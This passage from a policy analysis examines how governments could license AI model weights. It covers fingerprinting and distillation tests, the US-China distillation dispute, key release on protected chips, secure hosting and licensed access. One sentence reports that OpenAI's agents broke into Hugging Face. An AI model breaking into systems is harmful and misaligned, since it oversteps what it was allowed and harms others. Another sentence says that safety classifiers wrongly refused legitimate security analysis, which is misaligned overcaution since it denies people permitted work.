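| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of the weights | 15 models against 8 possible parents | 13 of 13 | None in 107 unrelated pairs |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Queries and the original's training order | Over 40 fine-tuned models | All but six, with p-values of about 1 in 100 million or less | Rate set in advance |
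| Nikolić and colleagues | Queries only | Over 600 models | 80–90% | 5–10% of reported matches |

Bin Adil and Aamir's method produced no false positives on 107 unrelated pairs of models, which is encouraging, but its true false-positive rate could still be almost 3%. The error rate of Nikolić and colleagues' method is too high to support a penalty without other evidence. Kuditipudi and colleagues warn that comparing models' replies can mislead, because two unrelated models trained on similar data may behave more alike than a model and one derived from it.

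Inherited traits can survive extensive further training. One of the models that Zhu and colleagues linked to Llama 2 had since been trained on another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the original amount. But *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two older fingerprints based on weights weakened clearly in some fine-tuned models, while a newer one stayed almost unchanged.

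Compression does little to hide a copy when investigators have the weights. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a heavily compressed copy of a Mistral model with its original and got a similarity of 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. They also analysed merged models, which combine the weights of several others, and in one case recovered the proportions to within about one percentage point of the published figures.

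Deliberate disguise is a bigger problem. It can defeat Zhu and colleagues' exact test, so they developed another that withstood the disguises they tried. This one reliably separated related from unrelated models but doesn't give exact probabilities. Bin Adil and Aamir note that attacks have beaten fingerprints that researchers had considered robust, and they don't claim their tool can catch every evasion.

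Escaping Kuditipudi and colleagues' test can mean damaging the model. Fine-tuning had made the three Pythia models with the weakest results much worse at predicting text. The main obstacle to using the test is that an outsider can check the result only if the developer reveals the order of its training data. Many developers would hesitate to do this for commercial or copyright reasons, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

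A dispute from July 2025 shows why investigators need a neutral test with a known error rate. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that people argued over the number for days until someone compared it with the roughly 0.3 to 0.7 found between unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. The group's analysis then disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could repeat it.

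### Distillation

Distillation is the hardest case because nobody copies a file. The new model is trained only on another model's replies, and it can start from its own random weights. Under Zhu and colleagues' definition, such a model is independent of its "teacher", the model that supplied the replies. Bin Adil and Aamir say that examining the weights for shared ancestry cannot detect distillation.

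Any evidence has to come from how the new model behaves. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) says it is quite difficult to establish from a model alone whether it was distilled from a teacher model. The task is much easier if investigators also have an earlier version of the suspect model, because they can examine what changed between the two. With that earlier version, the paper's method identified the right teacher with near-perfect accuracy, but the study did not cover models with several teachers or several rounds of distillation. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) presents a method that needs only texts from the suspect and the possible teachers. The possible teachers may also have learned from one another, so the suspect could resemble one of them because it was distilled from another.

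These tests are relevant to a dispute between the United States and China. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had been victims of distillation, according to Lawfare. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three Chinese laboratories. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that a White House memo made a similar accusation in April.

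Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises a joint advisory issued on 8 September by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The advisory names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allege, for example, that Z.AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' step-by-step reasoning. They also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of obtaining the data.

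The advisory lists warning signs in accounts and traffic, including use around the clock without normal pauses, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and groups of accounts that act together. The pattern matters more than any single user's volume, because Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an honest customer could easily reach. The agencies say that the companies also used resellers who hid where the requests came from, which makes it harder to link an account to a particular laboratory.

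China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*).

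The ministry is right that distillation is common, and many developers use it on their own models, but that doesn't answer the charge that these companies used false accounts to get round restrictions. Account records could be strong evidence for that charge. They are much weaker evidence for the agencies' larger claim that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy, because they show who collected the replies but not how much the replies contributed to the finished model.

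Outside researchers could test part of the larger claim. DeepSeek, Alibaba and several of the others publish the weights of successive models, and having the earlier versions makes a teacher model easier to identify. A positive result from a neutral laboratory would be more convincing than another government statement. It would also matter for policy. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for covert distillation that amounts to theft of intellectual property. A licence requirement covering only weights would not have applied to such distillation, since the American companies' weights never left their servers.

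### When the suspect model is out of reach

Investigators need either the suspect model's weights or its replies for any of these tests. A laboratory that runs a stolen model on a closed network provides neither. Investigators can query a publicly available model, but they may need many replies. Liu and colleagues used 128 queries to read one licensee's code from text, while Kuditipudi and colleagues used 5 million tokens for each model in the OLMo family. An operator that learns of a secret prompt can also block it. Nasery and colleagues therefore advise developers to assume each prompt works only once, which is another reason to plant thousands.

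Someone also has to suspect the model first. Miqu attracted attention quickly because its user posted it publicly and it performed unusually well. If the Kuala Lumpur bank sold its copy to a private buyer, BIS might not hear of it for years.

Once a marked copy turns up, BIS could question the bank, revoke its licence and refuse the next one. That prospect should make licensees more careful, but it does nothing about the copies already in circulation.

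## Licensing keys, hosts and access instead of files

A government cannot count the copies of a model file, so a licence could instead name something it can count: the chips that may decrypt the model, the site that may store it, or the customer who may use it over a network. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that hardware, unlike data and algorithms, is physical and that its holder can keep it from others.

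| | Key release | Secure hosting | Licensed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the licence names | Chips and software that may receive the decryption key | A site and its operator | A customer, a use and a volume |
| Record | Every request for the key | Who touched the weights, how much data left, audit results | Who the customer is and what it asked for |
| Who can check | Whoever runs the key service, or its auditor | Auditors at the site | The provider, and any authority it reports to |
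| How it fails | Someone breaks the chip's protection, or the approved software leaks | An insider or hacker copies the weights | False identities, resellers, distillation |

### A key for particular chips

If the American developer wants the Johor data centre to run its model without giving the operator a readable copy, it can send the weights encrypted and keep the key. The operator runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that even the machine's administrator cannot read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a combination of Intel processors and Nvidia accelerators that protects the weights in memory and on the connections between chips.

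Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describe similar exchanges, which work roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, signs the program that will run them, and writes a policy stating which hardware and software may have the key.
2. The operator starts the program. A verifier sends it a random number, and the servers return attestation evidence about their processors, accelerators and software, tied to that number.
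3. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware and accelerators that are not in protected mode.
4. The evidence includes a temporary public key that the program has just made. The key service uses it to encrypt the model's key, so only that program can open the reply.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering questions.

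The operator gains nothing by copying the encrypted file. Tracing custody now depends on the key and the hardware. The key service's log records which machines could decrypt the model, and a chip registry would record who should have those machines and where.

Nvidia's *Operations and Failure Handling* recommends that logs record the virtual machine, the software and policy versions, the time and the decision, but leave out confidential model names. A virtual machine is software that can run on different servers, so a licence would also have to require logs to include the accelerators' identifiers and the licence number. Logged refusals would also be useful because they would record attempts to start the model on an unlicensed chip.

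The developer can also withdraw the model by refusing to issue more keys. A model that is already running has its key, so the licence should require the program to renew its permission regularly and shut down if it can't. Nvidia's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* says that an emergency stop should leave a record of who ordered it, why and what it affected.

Fortanix, which sells key-management software, lists region among the conditions for releasing a key. Attestation alone doesn't show where a chip is, so location needs a separate check. If someone moved the servers to Shenzhen, the key service might keep sending them keys until a timing check or an inspection revealed the move.

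Speed is a smaller problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that Nvidia's protected mode slows a model with 8 billion parameters by under 7% and one with 70 billion by close to zero.

The arrangement depends heavily on whoever controls the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the developer uses a cloud company's service, a hacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the policy and decrypt the weights. The developer could run its own service, but building a secure one is difficult. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* treats the key-release authority as a separate role, so an independent body could fill it and send its log to BIS. Someone must also audit the approved program, because a flaw in it could leak the decrypted weights.

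The hardware is a weak point. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, which showed that someone with physical access to a server could use cheap equipment to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. SC Media reports that the attack could also yield attestation keys that undermine Nvidia's protected mode. An unapproved machine might then pass as an approved one. Intel (2025) responded that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this type, and neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. Nvidia's threat model also excludes physical attacks.

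That exclusion is a serious gap in an export licence, because the recipient owns the servers and controls the room, though it may be acceptable to a cloud company that guards its own building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, caution that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Key release therefore suits recipients that the government trusts not to attack their own machines, or sites where inspectors or cameras watch the racks. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes tying licensed weights to individual devices, which would give every customer physical possession of the protected hardware.

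### A secure host

A licence can instead specify where the weights are stored. The developer runs the model on its own servers in Johor, or approves a local operator to run it, and customers send their questions there. The government then needs a way to define how secure the site must be.

The research organisation RAND (2024) defined five security levels for model weights, based on which attackers each level should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

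| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of an added measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A log of who has access |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, with copies monitored |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their ordinary operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
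| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights stored on a completely isolated network |

RAND considered level 5 out of reach in 2024, and it offered the levels as guidance for security teams rather than as a compliance standard.

In December 2026 the two leading American laboratories were still near the middle of this scale. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in August that its security could not counter sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the required level. OpenAI says it uses multiple layers of protection. Ynet reports that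 Anthropic has delayed its next training run by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work. The Financial Times report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

A licence requiring level 4 today would apparently exclude both companies, while one accepting level 3 would leave the weights exposed to the foreign intelligence services that most worry the government. Hackers can attack servers in Virginia too, so keeping the weights there doesn't remove the risk. But each new site gives them another target, and RAND notes that one poorly protected extra copy can defeat otherwise thorough security. BIS could reasonably approve only a few foreign sites, accept level 3 for less dangerous models, and hold back the most dangerous ones until a host reaches level 4.

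Limits on outgoing data are especially useful for licensing because they are numerical and an auditor can check them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the preliminary limits the company introduced in 2025 and a rule that two people must authorise access to weights. If the limit were 10 megabits a second, a thief who used only a tenth of it to avoid attention would need 185 days to send out 2 terabytes of weights, or about 93 days after compressing them to half their size. An auditor could compare the amount of data leaving the site with the replies that customers received.

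Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The limits also don't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so level 4 includes guards, a ban on devices near the servers, and testers who try to steal the weights. Such a test is better evidence than a review of the paperwork, but it covers only the methods the testers think of.

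Even a perfectly secure host protects only the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can pass on some of the techniques behind a model in a brief conversation.

### A customer and a use

Under licensed access, the customer receives an account and the weights stay with the provider. The licence could specify the company, its owners, the permitted uses and a monthly token limit. The list of trusted partners in the June 2026 letters was close to such a licence. In April, Anthropic had already restricted an earlier Mythos model to a small group of partner companies because of its hacking abilities, according to iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*.

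A usage record shows what the customer did, whereas a shipping document gives the use that the buyer declared before delivery. If a clinic said it wanted help with discharge letters and someone using its account began asking for code to break into a bank, the provider could notice and suspend the account the same day. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cyber operations that the company found on its own service between December 2025 and August 2026. Counting chips in a data centre could not have revealed any of them. Anthropic disrupted each operation and, where appropriate, shared what it had learned with the authorities.

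The provider still sees only the requests and the identity the customer has given. Volume limits have the same weakness, because a cap works only if the provider can tell when many accounts belong to the same customer. In the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported, the average account would have stayed under a cap of 1,000 exchanges.

These records can expose private information, because a hospital's requests contain diagnoses and a manufacturer's may contain trade secrets. Some providers therefore sell a service that keeps no such records. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* says that a customer's prompts are readable only inside protected hardware, where Cohere cannot see them, and disappear after use. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that a subpoena can't make a provider hand over queries it can't read. The technology that protects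 weights from a host can therefore also remove the evidence of end use.

A possible compromise is to run the monitoring software inside the protected hardware and let it report only token counts and suspected violations. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* considers this use of protected hardware and finds that the cryptographic alternative, a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a reply, slows the model by several orders of magnitude. The customer would still have to trust the monitoring software, and any false alarm might lead someone to open a patient's file.

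Providers have to pay for the checks and turn away business, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Reddie observes that companies become gatekeepers for strategically important technology even though their incentives differ from the public's. A government would therefore need to audit their records. Customers come to depend on a service that the provider or its government can switch off, as Fable 5's users learned in June.

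### Weights that anyone can download

Key release, secure hosting and customer checks all stop working once a developer has published readable weights. The developer has no key left to withhold, and a customer it turns away can download the file and run it privately. RAND concludes that securing particular copies of a public model has no value.

The policy dispute is about what governments should do before that point. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, American officials debated restricting open-weight models, even though a closed model had carried out the attack. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The companies argued that defenders need models as capable as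 the attackers'. Hugging Face had used open-weight models to investigate the break-in because the safeguards on Anthropic's closed models misclassified its analysis as an attack.

Open weights also give customers independence. Shivam points out in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that an organisation can inspect such a model, adapt it and keep using it after the developer withdraws it. An American licence requirement wouldn't remove Chinese models from the internet. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, says its open-weight Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

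The case for controlling model weights before release is that publication can't be undone. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can no longer ban them or see what they are doing. Anthropic did not sign the July letter, and Shivam reports that it challenged the claim that openness inherently favours defenders. An attacker can use a new ability on the day of its release, while a defender must find the flaw, write a fix and persuade everyone to install it.

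The letter's argument is stronger against a ban on all open weights than against a review that approves nearly every model and blocks only one that would give the public a dangerous ability no downloadable model already offers. China's proposed automatic licences would create a checkpoint for such a review. But the added danger is hard to measure in advance, and a refusal achieves little if a laboratory in another country publishes an equivalent model a month later. For models that are already public, a licence requirement would mainly burden the companies that obey it.

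### Serving a foreign hospital group

Suppose the United States required a licence for a closed model with 2 trillion parameters, and a group of 12 Malaysian hospitals wanted to use it to summarise records and draft discharge letters. If each hospital produces about 1,000 documents a day, at 2,000 tokens each, the group needs about 24 million tokens a day.

The group could run the model on its own servers while the developer controlled the key, and the patients' records would never leave the hospitals. Nvidia names healthcare among the industries its protected systems are meant for. But the group would need at least four eight-chip H100 servers to hold the weights, and the chips would cost $1.1 million at $35,000 each. A Malaysian-owned group would also need a licence for the chips. Both licences could list the same 32 chips, so one inspection could check both. The key log would record where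 the model ran, but not what the doctors used it for. If the servers restarted while the key service was unreachable, the doctors could not use the model until the connection was restored.

An approved host in Johor would spare the hospitals the cost of the hardware and keep the records in Malaysia. If the developer also controlled the key, the host's staff couldn't normally read the weights. But storing the weights there would still give a foreign intelligence service one more site to attack.

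If the developer ran the model for the hospitals on servers in the United States, no weights would leave the country, and the developer's records could show who used the model and for what. The developer might cap the hospitals' combined use at 48 million tokens a day, twice the expected amount. Someone with a stolen login could use the spare 24 million a day to collect a billion tokens in about six weeks, so the cap alone wouldn't prevent distillation. A hospital account that suddenly asked for thousands of programming solutions would be much easier to spot.

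Access from the United States is the best choice if privacy rules allow the records to leave Malaysia, because it exposes the weights least and provides the most information about their use. If the records have to stay in the country, the developer should use the Johor host, keep control of the key, and have software inside the protected hardware report token counts and suspected misuse. The hospitals' own servers are a reasonable choice only if the records can't leave the buildings. For wards that must keep working without an outside connection, a smaller open-weight model would be better, and the group can download one today without an American licence.
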